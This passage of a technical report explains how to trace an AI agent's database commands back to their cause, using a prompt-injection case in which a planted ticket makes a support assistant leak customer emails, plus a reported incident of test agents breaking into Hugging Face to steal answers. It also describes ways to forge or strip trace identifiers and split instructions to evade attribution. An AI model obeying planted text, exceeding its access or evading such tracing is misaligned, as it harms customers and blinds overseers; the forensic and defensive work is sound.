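00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b9c7c989f97918e1-01
```

The first two digits give the version of the format. The 32 digits after them identify the whole request, and the next 16 identify the span that made the current call. The final `01` means that the system is keeping this trace as part of its sample. In the shop, the identifier would travel as follows:

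1. The web application receives the employee's question, creates the 32-digit number and passes it to the middleware.
2. The middleware opens a span under that number for each model call and tool call.
3. When the model replies with a tool call, the middleware sends it to the MCP server and adds `traceparent` to the request's `_meta` field, which has room for information about the request itself.
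4. The MCP server reads the value, opens its own span under the same number and runs the SQL.

The middleware writes the identifier in `_meta`, and the model supplies only the tool's name and arguments, so a planted instruction cannot easily change the identifier. HTTP has a header for the same purpose, but some MCP servers run as local programs without HTTP, and one HTTP connection can carry several tool calls.

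The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project reserved three keys in `_meta` for tracing: `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`. Its developers were concerned that programs would otherwise use different names, such as `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent`, which would break the link between their logs. The rule was included in the specification release of 28 July 2026, according to Model Context Protocol's *Support W3C Trace Context Propagation via _meta per SEP-414*. MCP servers written earlier may ignore the keys.

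A developer may also have to do more than install a recent version. Langfuse, which makes tracing software, notes that MCP clients and servers produce separate traces by default and that the developer must pass the context on to join them. MCP's official software kits differ in how much of this they handle. The Ruby kit passes the keys on unchanged, but the developer has to connect them to a tracing system, as Model Context Protocol's *Server Context* explains. For the Python kit, Kludex (2026), a member of the project, proposed code that sends the identifier and opens spans on both sides. The kit records those spans only after the developer configures OpenTelemetry.

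If even one component drops the value, the trace splits in two. This is most likely when a company uses someone else's MCP server and cannot see how it handles `_meta`.

Even when every component supports the identifier, it stops at the MCP server because the database's log entry has no field for it. The investigator therefore has a complete trace of the request but must still match its last step to the database log by timestamp.

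### Identifiers in SQL comments

A SQL comment is text that the database ignores when it runs a statement but normally keeps in its log. SQLCommenter is an open format that uses this to carry the identifier over the last step. SQLCommenter's *Specification* places the comment after the statement, as a list of names and values. If the shop's MCP server used it, the entry for the theft would look like this:

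```
2026-10-06 09:12:51.630 UTC support_app shop [21902]: LOG:  AUDIT:
  SESSION,3318,1,READ,SELECT,TABLE,public.customers,
  "SELECT id, name, email FROM customers
  /*traceparent='00-7c1e09b2d4a84f6f9b3a52e8c07d16f4-3e5f8a1c90b7d264-01'*/",
  <not logged>
```

The investigator searches the stored traces for the 32-digit number and gets one run. If the shop also stored the text, that run contains the employee's question and the paragraph in ticket 8821. The match doesn't depend on the clocks or the pooled connections. OpenTelemetry's guide to its MySQL instrumentation shows such a comment appearing in that database's general log, and the documentation of opentelemetry_sqlcommenter, a library for the programming language Elixir, shows the same for PostgreSQL.

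Operators have to turn this on themselves. OpenTelemetry's conventions allow instrumentation to add the comments but do not require it, and the rule is still marked as in development.

Some libraries leave the comment off a command when its trace is not sampled. Prisma, which many web applications use to reach their databases, adds `traceparent` only when tracing is on and the system is sampling the current span. A shop that kept 10 per cent of its traces through such a library would have about 90,000 commands a day with no identifier. The identifier could not lead to a trace that was never kept, but it could have led to text in separate storage or to the web application's own log.

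Models often explain their queries in SQL comments, which can interfere with the comment that carries the identifier. According to the Ortus Books manual for qb, a query-building library, qb adds no comment to a statement that already contains one. If a library follows this rule, an attacker could suppress the identifier by getting the model to include a comment in its query. An attacker could also have the model write a false `traceparent` that points to another employee's request. The program that adds the real comment should therefore first remove any comments from the generated SQL.

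Because the comment comes at the end of the statement, a log that limits the length of its entries would cut off the identifier first when a generated query is too long.

### Session variables and query tags

Before running a command, the MCP server can store the trace identifier in a session variable, a value set on the database connection that stays there until something changes it. In PostgreSQL, it could use `application_name`, which an administrator can add to the prefix of every log line. The SQL stays unchanged, so comments written by the model do not affect the identifier.

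Connection pooling makes this method risky. On connection 21902, one of employee B's commands ran between two of employee A's. If the server had set the variable only for A's first command, the log would have assigned B's command to A's trace. An investigator would probably trust the wrong identifier, whereas a missing one would prompt a search. The server must set the variable before every command, which can require an extra trip to the database, according to sysdesign-wiki, an anonymous reference site. PostgreSQL's `SET LOCAL` reduces the risk because the value disappears at the end of the transaction, a group of commands that succeed or fail together. However, if a tool runs any SQL, the model could generate its own `SET` command and overwrite the identifier.

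A query tag is a label that a broker, such as an MCP server, attaches to each statement to name the tool that issued it. sysdesign-wiki's *Tool-tagged query attribution* describes an MCP server that does this for Lakebase, Databricks's PostgreSQL service. The account is second-hand and notes that the original announcement didn't specify where the tag goes. If the tag sits on the connection, it has the same problem with connection pools as a session variable. Some PostgreSQL installations also truncate such labels in the log. The broker has to apply the tag, because an agent that labels its own commands could use another tool's name.

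In the shop, a tag with only the tool's name would add little, since every generated command comes from `run_query`. It helps a company where many agents share one database account, because it narrows the search to one agent. With the trace identifier added, the tag would serve the same purpose as a SQL comment.

### Connecting as the end user

Instead of labelling commands, an operator can have the assistant log in to the database as the person who asked. Microsoft's *Audit Frontier AI Agents with SQL MCP Server* (2026) compares three ways for an MCP server to connect to Azure SQL, the company's cloud database. With a username and password, the audit log has the name from the connection settings. With a managed identity, which replaces the password with an identity that Azure gives the server, the log names the server. The third way is called on-behalf-of:

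1. The employee signs in through Microsoft Entra ID, the company's identity service, and receives a token, a signed proof of who they are.
2. The agent forwards the token to the MCP server.
3. The MCP server exchanges it for a second token that Azure SQL accepts for the same employee.
4. The server opens a connection with that token, and the database applies the employee's own permissions.
5. The audit log records the employee's name and the statement. It also has a field, `obo_middle_tier_app_id`, for the application that connected on the employee's behalf.

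The last field lets an investigator separate what an employee did through the assistant from what they did with an ordinary database client.

The method gives each employee a separate connection, so the application loses much of the benefit of pooling. It also rules out response caching, in which the server stores an answer and reuses it when someone asks again, because the second person would receive the answer without a permission check or an entry in the audit log. Microsoft's software rejects any configuration that enables both the method and caching.

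Oracle keeps a shared database account and passes the user's identity along with it. In its example, Alice (an employee), Bob (a manager) and a finance user each ask an assistant for the expense claims they can access. All three requests run the same SQL under the account `EXPENSE_MCP`. The MCP server stores the signed-in user's name in the database session as `OAUTH_SUB`. A database rule then uses that name to add a condition to the query. Alice gets her own claim, Bob gets the two that await his approval, and the finance user gets all three with their bank account numbers, which the database masks for the others.

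`OAUTH_SUB` can be empty when the SQL arrives by another route, for example when someone types it into Oracle's SQL worksheet. The rule in the example then returns no rows, which is the safe result, but an audit that relied on the same value would be missing the name. The value helps an investigator only if an administrator has set up the audit entries to include it.

A graph database can work the same way. Lee's *From Identity Vacuum to Identity Driven Access Control* describes a Neo4j MCP server that forwards the user's token with every query. When a manager, an analyst and an outside reader ask for the latest on a company, the server runs the same Cypher pattern for all three, but the analyst's results leave out the confidential documents and the outside reader's include only public ones. Lee, an engineer at Neo4j, cautions that when he wrote, most ready-made AI chat programs could not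 pass on such tokens, so a company would probably have to build its own.

Together, these measures would stop some of the attacks on the 2023 job market. Even if user 1 claimed to be user 2, the database would return only the rows that user 1 is allowed to see.

Recording the user's identity would not explain the theft in the shop. The log would show that employee A read every customer's email address, but A had asked for a summary of tickets, and the instruction to read the addresses came from the customer behind ticket 8821. Microsoft says its design lets the database show "which user caused this query". That is accurate when the user typed the request, but here the log would identify the wrong person. The same article also says the database records "the user context that authorized the action", which fits both cases better.

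A personal account may even make an investigation harder. Investigators who see an entry under `support_app`, a shared login, know they still have to find out who was behind it. If the entry is under A's name, they may assume A was responsible, and the employer could discipline A for it. Logging the trace identifier alongside the employee's name avoids this mistake, because investigators can use the identifier to find the text that the model had read. Narrower permissions would reduce the theft but not prevent it, because A still needs access to customer records to do the job.

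### Platforms that store the question with the SQL

When one company runs the model, the middleware and the database, it can write the question and the command into the same record. Snowflake does this in Cortex Analyst, its service for turning questions into SQL. Snowflake's *CORTEX_ANALYST_REQUESTS_V view* lists the columns of a log with one row for each request, and several of them bear on an investigation:

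| Column | What it contains | Limit for an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| `latest_question` | The most recent question in the request | An attack spread over several messages needs `request_body`, the full request |
| `generated_sql` | The SQL that Cortex Analyst wrote | Does not show whether anyone ran it |
| `user_id` | The Snowflake user who sent the request | Identifies only the application if its users share a login |
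| `request_id` | An identifier for this request | Useful only where another log repeats it |
| `source` | The identifier of the agent request that led to this one, if any | Empty when no agent was involved |
| `tables_referenced` | The full names of the tables that Cortex Analyst used | Gives no rows or values |
| `primary_role_name` | The role that created the semantic model, the description of the data that Cortex Analyst works from | Easy to mistake for the role of the person asking |

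An investigator with this log can read the employee's words and the resulting SQL side by side, which the shop's default records would not allow. But the log has no column for the ID of an executed query, so to show that the SQL ran, the investigator must find the same text in the database's query history, under the same user and at about the same time. This is easier than matching by time alone, though two people who ask the same question can produce the same SQL.

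Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst administrator monitoring* explains that Snowflake built the log mainly to help developers improve their semantic models, and the access rules reflect that. Reading the log for a single model also requires permission to read the underlying tables. That per-model log omits any request whose sender supplied the semantic model within the request. Those requests appear only in the complete view, which requires a special role. New rows take one or two minutes to appear, which matters for a live alarm but hardly for an investigation.

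Snowflake's service for agents links the writing of a query to its execution in a single trace. *Monitor Cortex Agent requests* defines a turn as a user's message and the agent's full response, and each turn has exactly one trace. The trace's spans cover the model's planning, the tool calls, the execution of SQL and the writing of the answer, each with its inputs and outputs. If the shop's assistant ran on this service, a search for one trace identifier would return, in order, the employee's question, the messages the agent read, the query that carried out the theft and the reply to ticket 8821. A search by session identifier could also return unrelated conversations, because a Snowflake session can contain many.

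Users without a particular account-level privilege see only the tool names, token counts and timings in these traces, which is about as much as OpenTelemetry's default trace shows. The text is still recorded, and an administrator can grant access to it. For agents that come inside another company's packaged application, Snowflake removes details of how the provider built the agent before it writes the record, so nobody can restore those details later.

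An investigator should also note the agent's version number rather than its alias. Snowflake records which version of the agent served each turn, but its interface shows the alias that currently points to that version. If the shop moved the alias `production` to a new version after the attack, the interface would no longer show that label on the attack's traces.

These records are complete only inside the platform. When the agent calls an outside database through MCP, the trace includes the call and the result, but that database keeps its own log under its own account. Linking the trace to that log requires an identifier recorded in both.

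### Where to capture the record

Operators can collect evidence in the application, a gateway, the database or the operating system. A gateway between the application and the model handles prompts, while one between the application and the database handles SQL.

| Capture point | Can record | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Application or middleware | Employee, question, assembled context, model output, order of the tool calls | Actions outside its own code, and any text that its settings leave out |
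| Gateway or proxy | Prompts and replies of every application behind it, or all SQL that passes through it | The other half of the exchange, and traffic that takes another route |
| Database engine | Every command by any route, its account and its full text | The question, the context, and anything that happens after the data leaves |
| Operating system | Processes, files and network connections, and in some designs the decrypted prompts | Work on other machines, and which request a busy program was serving |

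The application is the only one of the four that normally has the cause and the command together, but it records only what its own code does. An agent that can run shell commands could start PostgreSQL's command-line program and query the database directly. The application might then record a successful tool call named "execute script", while the SQL appeared only in the database log, without any identifier.

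One gateway can cover many applications, including those whose developers never turned on tracing. A model gateway has the full prompt, because the application must send it. But unless both sides pass on an identifier, an investigator must match the model gateway's log with the database proxy's log by time.

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, tried the fourth option. AgentSight uses eBPF, a feature of the Linux kernel that lets small monitoring programs run inside it. One such program reads the agent's traffic with the model at the point where the encryption library handles it as plain text. Another records the processes that the agent starts, the files it opens and the connections it makes. AgentSight then joins the two streams with three signals:

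- Process lineage: it follows every process that the agent starts, and the processes that those start in turn.
- Time: it looks for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply from the model.
- Matching content: it looks for file names, web addresses or commands from the reply in the actions that follow.

At the shop's 20 commands a second, the time window would contain 2 to 10 commands, so identifying the one a prompt produced has to depend mostly on the other signals.

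In the one test of its overhead, AgentSight increased run time by an average of 2.9 per cent. Zheng and colleagues had Claude Code, a coding agent, carry out three tasks, three times each with AgentSight and three times without. Run time rose by 3.4 per cent for studying a code repository, 4.9 per cent for writing code and 0.4 per cent for compiling. With so few runs, the smallest difference, about a third of a second in 92, could be chance. The test also involved only one agent on one server, so it is weak evidence of how much AgentSight would slow a database application with hundreds of users.

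The researchers also staged an indirect prompt injection. A project's instructions sent a coding agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent then read the server's list of user accounts and sent it to an outside machine. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, which a second language model flagged as inconsistent with the agent's stated goal. This is a good result for an attack that is hard to detect, but it is a single case, and the researchers give no false-alarm rate.

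AgentSight's design suits an agent that works on one computer for one person. The shop's middleware serves all employees from the same program, so process lineage would not separate A's request from B's. The middleware also sends its queries over connections that are already open, so they would not appear among the new connections that AgentSight monitors. The SQL itself would be the only good clue, and AgentSight would have to read the database traffic to use it. The boundaries it monitors are tamper-proof, as Zheng and colleagues describe them, only while the agent lacks administrator rights on the machine, since an administrator can switch off the monitoring.

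In an application like the shop's, the trace and the database log, linked by an identifier in a SQL comment, together record the steps from question to command. A company whose agents can run shell commands also needs operating system records, because those agents can reach the database without going through the code that writes the trace.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, by exploiting flaws in the software that processes uploaded datasets. This was not a text-to-SQL attack, but the evidence was split in much the same way. Hugging Face had a record of what happened on its servers, while another company had the record of the models that did it.

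Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes an intrusion by an autonomous agent system. The company rebuilt the timeline from more than 17,000 recorded events, which it sorted with language models. It also listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. It did not know which model was behind the attack, but suggested either a hosted model that had been tricked into ignoring its rules or an unrestricted model with public weights.

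Neither was right. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had done it. They were taking an internal test of their hacking skills, with some of their safeguards reduced, and tried to steal the test's solutions, which they guessed Hugging Face might store.

Linking the Hugging Face intrusion to OpenAI's research systems took several days, although the dates overlapped. OpenAI's technical report gives the sequence. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, but nothing yet connected it to Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside storage account that the agents had used, and told Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response.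 It also reported that the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account had come up in its investigation.

These shared values served as a correlation identifier, though nobody had planned them as one. According to OpenAI, the matching credentials raised the possibility that both companies were investigating the same event. The server name and the account strengthened the case. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives a simpler version, based on a conference talk by OpenAI, in which the company realised its part when it asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials that were already cancelled.

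Hugging Face's later, more detailed timeline depended on another piece of luck. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the timeline's summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents had run their campaign from a machine at a third company, and Hugging Face recovered some of their logs from it while stopping the intrusion. Its staff matched those logs to Hugging Face's own server records and deciphered most of the commands that the agents had encrypted.

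Such a detailed record of actions reveals something about their purpose. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent had made every destructive request to the cloud service with the setting `DryRun=True`, which simulates an action without carrying it out. He took this as a sign that it was exploring and did not mean to break things. OpenAI's records showed the task that had led the agent to explore. If the agents had belonged to someone who kept no logs or refused to share them, Hugging Face would have had thousands of reconstructed commands but could only have guessed at the instruction that led to them.

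## What a complete record contains, and how to trace a command to its cause

An investigator who finds a suspicious command needs to know who asked for what, what the model read and wrote, what ran and why the system allowed it, and where the results went. The organization must decide before an attack which fields to log to answer these questions, because much of the information exists only while a request is running.

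### The fields an investigator needs

| Question | Fields to record |
|---|---|
| Who asked? | Employee, session, time, the question as typed, trace identifier |
| What did the model see? | Every piece of the assembled context, in order, with its source, identifier, hash and text; who supplied each retrieved item, and when |
| What did it write? | Full output of each model call; the model requested and the model that answered; settings; versions of the prompt template, tool list and middleware |
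| What ran? | The command as generated, the command as executed, the tables it used |
| What allowed it? | Database account and its permissions at that moment; each policy rule that applied, its version and its result; who approved the command, if anyone did |
| What came back, and where did it go? | Rows returned by the database, rows passed to the model, every destination of the output |

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and any change gives a different one, but nobody can reconstruct a long text from its hash. A logged hash is therefore useful only for checking a copy of the text. If the attacker edits the message in ticket 8821, the logged hash will show that the wording has changed since the model read it, but the shop will have lost the original. Hashes are enough for text that the shop controls and keeps elsewhere,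 such as old versions of its prompt template. For anything that outsiders can write or change, the shop needs to log the text itself.

Each piece of the context needs its own hash. With a single hash for the whole context, one missing character would stop an investigator from confirming any of it.

The command that the database executes can differ from the one the model generated. A checking tool may rewrite the draft, the middleware may add a row limit, and the database may add a condition, as in Oracle's example with expense claims. If the shop recorded only the generated command, an investigator could report the theft of a whole table when a row limit had cut the result to 100 customers. If it recorded only the executed command, the investigator could blame the model for something the middleware had added.

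The policy result should also record why a command was allowed. A command can go through because a rule permits it, because no rule mentions it, or because the check failed and the software ran the command anyway, and each case needs a different fix. When a person approves a command, the record should include what that person saw, because someone shown only the name `run_query` has not approved any particular SQL.

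The supplier of a retrieved item usually appears in the record of an earlier request, which has a different trace identifier. The item's own identifier connects the two records.

### The complete record of the theft

Suppose the shop had recorded all these fields on 6 October, and that its middleware passes at most 200 rows of any result to the model. Its record of the attack could look like this, with the first two model calls left out and the hashes shortened:

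```
TRACE     7c1e09b2d4a84f6f9b3a52e8c07d16f4
REQUEST   2026-10-06 09:12:49.380 UTC, employee A, web session 5d20
          question: Summarise today's open tickets

CALL 3    requested support-model
          answered by support-model-2026-08-12
          temperature 0, middleware 4.2.1
CONTEXT   1  prompt template, version 14         5b0c...
          2  tool list, version 6                e41d...
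          3  question from employee A            77a2...
          4  query 1 and its result, 3 tickets   1f98...
          5  query 2                             d2c7...
          6  message 55291, from customer 301    a06b...  text kept
          7  message 55297, from customer 377    38d4...  text kept
          8  message 55304, from customer 402    c93e...  text kept
OUTPUT    run_query: SELECT id, name, email FROM customers
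POLICY    rule set 9, rule 4 (assistant may read customers): allow
          human approval: not required
EXECUTED  span 3e5f8a1c90b7d264, account support_app
          same text, plus traceparent comment
          table public.customers, 40,000 rows returned
          rows 1-200 passed to the model

CALL 4    context: items 1-8, query 3, customer rows 1-200
OUTPUT    post_reply: ticket 8821, 200 names and email addresses
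POLICY    rule set 9, rule 11 (assistant may answer tickets): allow
SENT      09:13:29.204, visible to customer 402
          customer 402 opened the page at 09:15:02
```

Employee A asked only for a summary. The model then read eight pieces of text, three of which came from outside the company, and wrote a query for every customer's name and email address. The database ran that query unchanged except for the comment. Rule 4 allowed it because the shop lets the assistant read the customer table and sets no limit on the number of rows. The database returned 40,000 rows, of which 200 reached the attacker.

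From these answers, the shop can tell that 200 customers' addresses left the company and that someone opened the page, so it can warn those customers first. It can also add a row limit to rule 4. It has good reason to clear employee A and investigate customer 402's account, although the record identifies only the account, which someone may have stolen.

The record of the manager's newsletter request of 5 October would have the same account, SQL, table and row count. But it would show that the manager asked for a customer list and that the context contained no message from a customer. The two lines in the database log are identical, so they could not show these differences.

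### Zhang and colleagues' monitoring scheme

The most detailed published list of this kind starts from the attacks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, divide a request into eight stages:

1. The user submits a prompt.
2. The client, their name for the middleware, asks the MCP service which tools are available.
3. The client sends a combined prompt to the model, which may also draw on document indexes and stored memory.
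4. The model returns an intermediate response and a plan for using tools.
5. The client runs the tools and collects the results.
6. The client assembles the final prompt.
7. The model writes the final response.
8. The client delivers it to the user.

For each of 14 categories of threat, they then list the routes an attacker could use and the evidence to log at the stages where each route appears. For instructions hidden in retrieved documents, the evidence includes the documents' identifiers, ranks, hashes, sources and text. For access to documents that a user should not see, the evidence is a log of the user, query and document, which an auditor can compare with the access rules. For misuse of powerful tools, the evidence includes the results of permission checks and any arguments outside the normal range.

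Much of this scheme matches the fields above. It also covers changes to an agent's long-term memory, with the author of each change, and changes to the index between builds. Either could lead an investigator to text that the attacker planted long before the attack. For database work, the scheme omits the SQL that the database executed and the number of rows it returned, and it doesn't explain how to match log entries from different stages.

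Zhang and colleagues wrote a position paper, which argues for the scheme without an experiment. Nobody can tell from it how many attacks the listed signals would catch or how many false alarms they would raise. The hostile ticket shows why that matters. The attacker's paragraph reaches the model at stage 5, in a tool's result, where the scheme has three checks:

- Does the result have unexpected fields or data types? It doesn't, because the paragraph is text in a column meant for text.
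- Does the result contain instructions where the application expects data? It does, but so do ordinary complaints, since customers write sentences such as "send me a new lamp".
- Does the result sit at the end of the prompt, where a model is more likely to follow it? In an agent, the newest result normally sits there.

The second check assumes that services return structured data, which is true of a stock price but not of a support message. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge more generally that a legitimate complex instruction may look the same as a malicious one. They also note that rigorous logging is infeasible for anyone with only outside access to a closed system, and they call on cloud providers to offer a controlled view of what happens inside.

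They want investigators to produce a report that traces an incident to its root cause, but don't specify how to find it. The cause is easy to find in the shop's record because one of the three short messages is a plain request for the customer list. It would be harder to find among fifty long documents, or if an intermediate model had reworded the instruction, as happened in *OMNI-LEAK*.

### Provenance graphs

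A provenance graph is a network that shows how data and actions led to one another. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on tracing agents and defines such a graph for an agent's run. Its nodes are pieces of information, such as a retrieved document, and steps, such as a tool call. Its edges have types, which distinguish "this step used that document" from "this document supports that claim". The paper separates the two because a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it.

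*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that records such graphs by extending PROV, a web standard for describing where data came from. Developers add one line above each MCP tool and wrap the object that calls the model. The software records the prompt, the response, the model's name and settings, and the tool's inputs and outputs. It also links each tool run to the model calls that informed it.

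The demonstration used a simulated metal 3D-printing process in which a model chooses the settings for each layer and each choice affects the next. A user could start from a surprising decision, retrieve the prompt and response behind it, trace the inputs back to the original sensor data, and find the later layers that the decision affected. The evaluation consists of five such queries, with no measure of accuracy and no attacker trying to mislead the system.

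In the shop, the same kind of graph would lead back from the reply in ticket 8821, through model call 4, the customer query and model call 3, to the eight pieces of context that call 3 used. It wouldn't show which piece made the model write the query, because identical edges link all eight to the call. The problem grows with the length of the run, because the middleware resends earlier text at each step. If every call adds one piece, a run of 50 calls has 50 × 51 / 2 = 1,275 such edges.

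Investigators of ordinary computer intrusions call this dependency explosion. *SherAgent* (Li, Shen et al., 2026) studied more than 10,000 security alerts at a large internet company and found that dependency explosion and missing log events were major causes of failed investigations. In one case, a Python program contacted a malicious address, but the log had no event for the script it ran. The recorded links led only to harmless programs such as the Windows file manager. The script had arrived as a text file and was later renamed, which an investigator could learn only by reading the commands.

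Their tool, SherAgent, uses a language model to read such commands and choose which branch to follow. It succeeded in 92.2 per cent of test investigations, 31.1 percentage points more than the company's previous tool. Each investigation cost less than ten US cents and took less than four minutes. These are the developers' own figures. SherAgent works on operating-system logs, which contain no prompts, but its approach could help where an MCP server drops the trace identifier and splits a trace in two.

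A model used as the investigator can raise false alarms. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, tested five models on system logs from 51 scenarios. When the models correctly identified an attack, their explanations were mostly accurate, but they also reported many kinds of harmless activity as attacks. They were especially sensitive to unusual names and high volumes, so a model could mistake a large newsletter export for an attack.

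### Tracking untrusted data

Another approach, called taint tracking, labels data when it enters the system. The middleware marks each customer message as untrusted, and anything a program computes from the message inherits the mark. If a marked value reaches a sensitive action, the software stops the action or records the path the value took. Security engineers have long used taint tracking on conventional programs, where they can follow a value from one variable to the next.

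Tracing stops at a language model, because its output doesn't show which words came from which input. The cautious rule is to mark the whole output as untrusted if any input was untrusted. In the shop, every command after the second query would then be marked, including the harmless lookup of three customers' names. The rule would never miss an attack through a customer message, but it would flag every summary of the day's tickets.

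The mark also has to survive storage. In He's experiment with building regulations, for example, LightRAG's descriptions of entities no longer carried the names of their source documents.

Designers can reduce the false alarms by keeping untrusted text away from decisions. In one design, a model that sees only the employee's question plans the steps, and the customer messages can fill in values but cannot add a step. A planted paragraph could still falsify the summary, but it could not produce a query for all customers. This design is less flexible, because some tasks legitimately depend on what a message asks for. Wang, Zhang and colleagues include several systems that track untrusted data, but they advise readers to discount conclusions in this area, where many of the papers have not been peer reviewed. They found no benchmark in their collection that tests a complete chain from source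 to outcome. The collection is a selection built from 15 starting works, so such a benchmark may exist outside it.

### Removing text to see what changes

A more direct test is to replay a saved call with and without each suspicious text. Call 3 contains three customer messages, which give eight combinations, so running each combination 100 times takes 800 model calls. Suppose the hostile query appears in 60 of the 100 runs with all three messages, in 60 of the 100 with only message 55304, and in none of the runs without that message. Together with the recorded output of 6 October, that would be strong evidence that message 55304 caused the query.

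Longer contexts need a shortcut, and the three obvious ones fail in different ways. Let P be the probability that the model produces the suspicious output. One method removes each text in turn and scores it by how far P falls. Another gives the model each text alone and uses P as the score. A third computes each text's Shapley value by adding the texts one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much that text raises P. The table applies these methods to three invented attacks on the shop, assuming that P is 0.6 when the model has a complete instruction and 0 otherwise.

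| Attack | Score when removed | Score when alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message has the whole instruction | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Two messages each have the whole instruction | 0 for both | 0.6 for both | 0.3 for both |
| Two messages have half the instruction each | 0.6 for both | 0 for both | 0.3 for both |

An attacker can defeat the first method by writing the same instruction in two tickets, because removing either one leaves the other in place. An attacker can defeat the second by splitting the instruction, so that one message defines "the usual list" as every customer's name and address and another asks for the usual list. The Shapley value works in all three cases, but for n texts it averages over n! orders, so in practice researchers sample some of them.

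Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, make this affordable by searching in groups:

1. Divide the context into more groups than the number of texts to find, which is five by default.
2. Score each group, using the Shapley value and the two simpler methods.
3. Keep the five groups with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Split the remaining groups in half and repeat until each contains one text.

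The Shapley score averages only the largest fifth of a group's gains, because a text that completes an argument adds a lot in some orders and nothing in others. The final score is the highest of the three methods' scores.

Their tests covered two kinds of attack. In the first, they inserted the same hostile instruction five times into documents averaging about 11,000 words, split into 100-word passages. In the second, they planted five false texts per question in a database of 2.7 million texts, from which the system retrieved 50. Precision is the share of the named texts that were hostile, and recall is the share of hostile texts that the method named. The model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

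| Method | Planted instructions: precision / recall | Seconds | Planted facts: precision / recall | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to cite its sources | 0.22 / 0.17 | 2.2 | 0.74 / 0.74 | 0.9 |
| Remove each text | 0.17 / 0.13 | 192.1 | 0.24 / 0.24 | 32.5 |
| Give each text alone | 0.94 / 0.77 | 4.2 | 0.87 / 0.87 | 1.8 |
| Shapley value, few orders | 0.68 / 0.55 | 455.9 | 0.82 / 0.82 | 152.2 |
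| TracLLM | 0.94 / 0.77 | 403.7 | 0.89 / 0.89 | 144.2 |

The recall of 0.77 understates how well the method works. Each method could identify at most five passages, but there were often more than five hostile ones because an instruction split across two passages counted twice.

In these tests, giving the model each text alone worked as well as TracLLM, or nearly as well, and took about a hundredth of the time. But when two planted texts had to work together, in a test with GPT-4o-mini, it found 14 per cent of the hostile texts, compared with 95 per cent for TracLLM. An investigator could start with the faster method and use TracLLM if no single text reproduces the output.

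Another test, closer to the case of a database agent, used a healthcare agent that planned its actions from 50 remembered examples, three of which the researchers had poisoned. TracLLM found at least 98 per cent of the poisoned examples in each of five attacks. The attacks succeeded in 74 to 93 per cent of cases before the researchers removed the examples TracLLM flagged, and in at most 7 per cent afterwards.

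TracLLM always names five texts, even if only one is hostile or none is, so someone has to read them. Wang, Zou and colleagues prove that it finds all the responsible texts, but they assume that the output appears exactly when all of those texts are present or exactly when at least one is. Real models don't always follow either pattern. The proof also requires that TracLLM be allowed to name at least as many texts as there are responsible ones. The calculation needs the probability of a given output, which many commercial services don't provide. TracLLM can instead compare the wording of outputs, or the investigator can run the model repeatedly and count how often the output appears, but both methods need the original model version.

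Tracing takes too much server time for routine use. Seven minutes on a server with four graphics processors is acceptable for investigating one theft, but at that rate the shop's 1,000 false alarms a day would take about 112 hours of server time. The shop's contexts are short, though, and would take much less time than these documents.

Later methods try to be more efficient or work at a finer scale. *AttnTrace* (2025) uses attention weights, which measure how strongly each word draws on earlier ones, so an investigator needs access to the model's internals. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) first finds the step that mattered, then the sentence within it. In one case study, an agent read an email with a planted instruction and sent out a person's address data. The method picked out the step that returned the email and gave the planted sentence the highest score within it. A single case does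 not show how often the method would succeed.

### When legitimate data looks like an attack

Some defenses apply the same idea before a command runs. *CausalArmor* (2026) compares how much the user's request and each untrusted part of the context support a proposed action. By default, it checks only actions such as writing and sending, so in the shop it would let the customer query run unchecked and then check the reply. It also scores each tool result as a whole, so it could not separate the attacker's message from the other two customer messages returned in the same result. *AttriGuard* (2026) classifies a tool call as driven by outside data if that data had more influence on the call than the user's request warrants.

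The hard part is deciding how far a user's request allows other data to influence the agent's actions. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to transfer money to Alice. The agent looks up her account number with a tool, so the tool's output has to influence the transfer. If the output instead led the agent to pay Mallory, it would also influence the transfer, but without the user's permission.

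They built 24 matched cases to separate the two. Each case had two versions with the same action. In one, the user supplied a required value, such as the account number, and in the other, a legitimate tool supplied it. When the tool supplied the value, the *CausalArmor*-style score moved towards "attack" in all 24 cases, with each of the two models used to calculate it. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than replacing Alice with Mallory did. A threshold high enough to avoid flagging any of the harmless cases would miss most of the unauthorised ones.

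Ahad and colleagues found a similar overlap in the decisions of *AttriGuard*, which blocked 47.1 per cent of the authorised actions and 36.3 per cent of the matched unauthorised ones. The difference could be due to chance. The 24 cases are constructed, and the researchers had to rebuild *CausalArmor*'s score from its published description because its code was not available. The results therefore show a weakness in the measurement, but not how often it would cause trouble in a working system. However, the researchers found the same pattern in ordinary benchmark tasks, where the user's words were the main influence on 75 per cent of sensitive actions when the user supplied the necessary value, but on only 16.7 per cent when the agent had to look it up.

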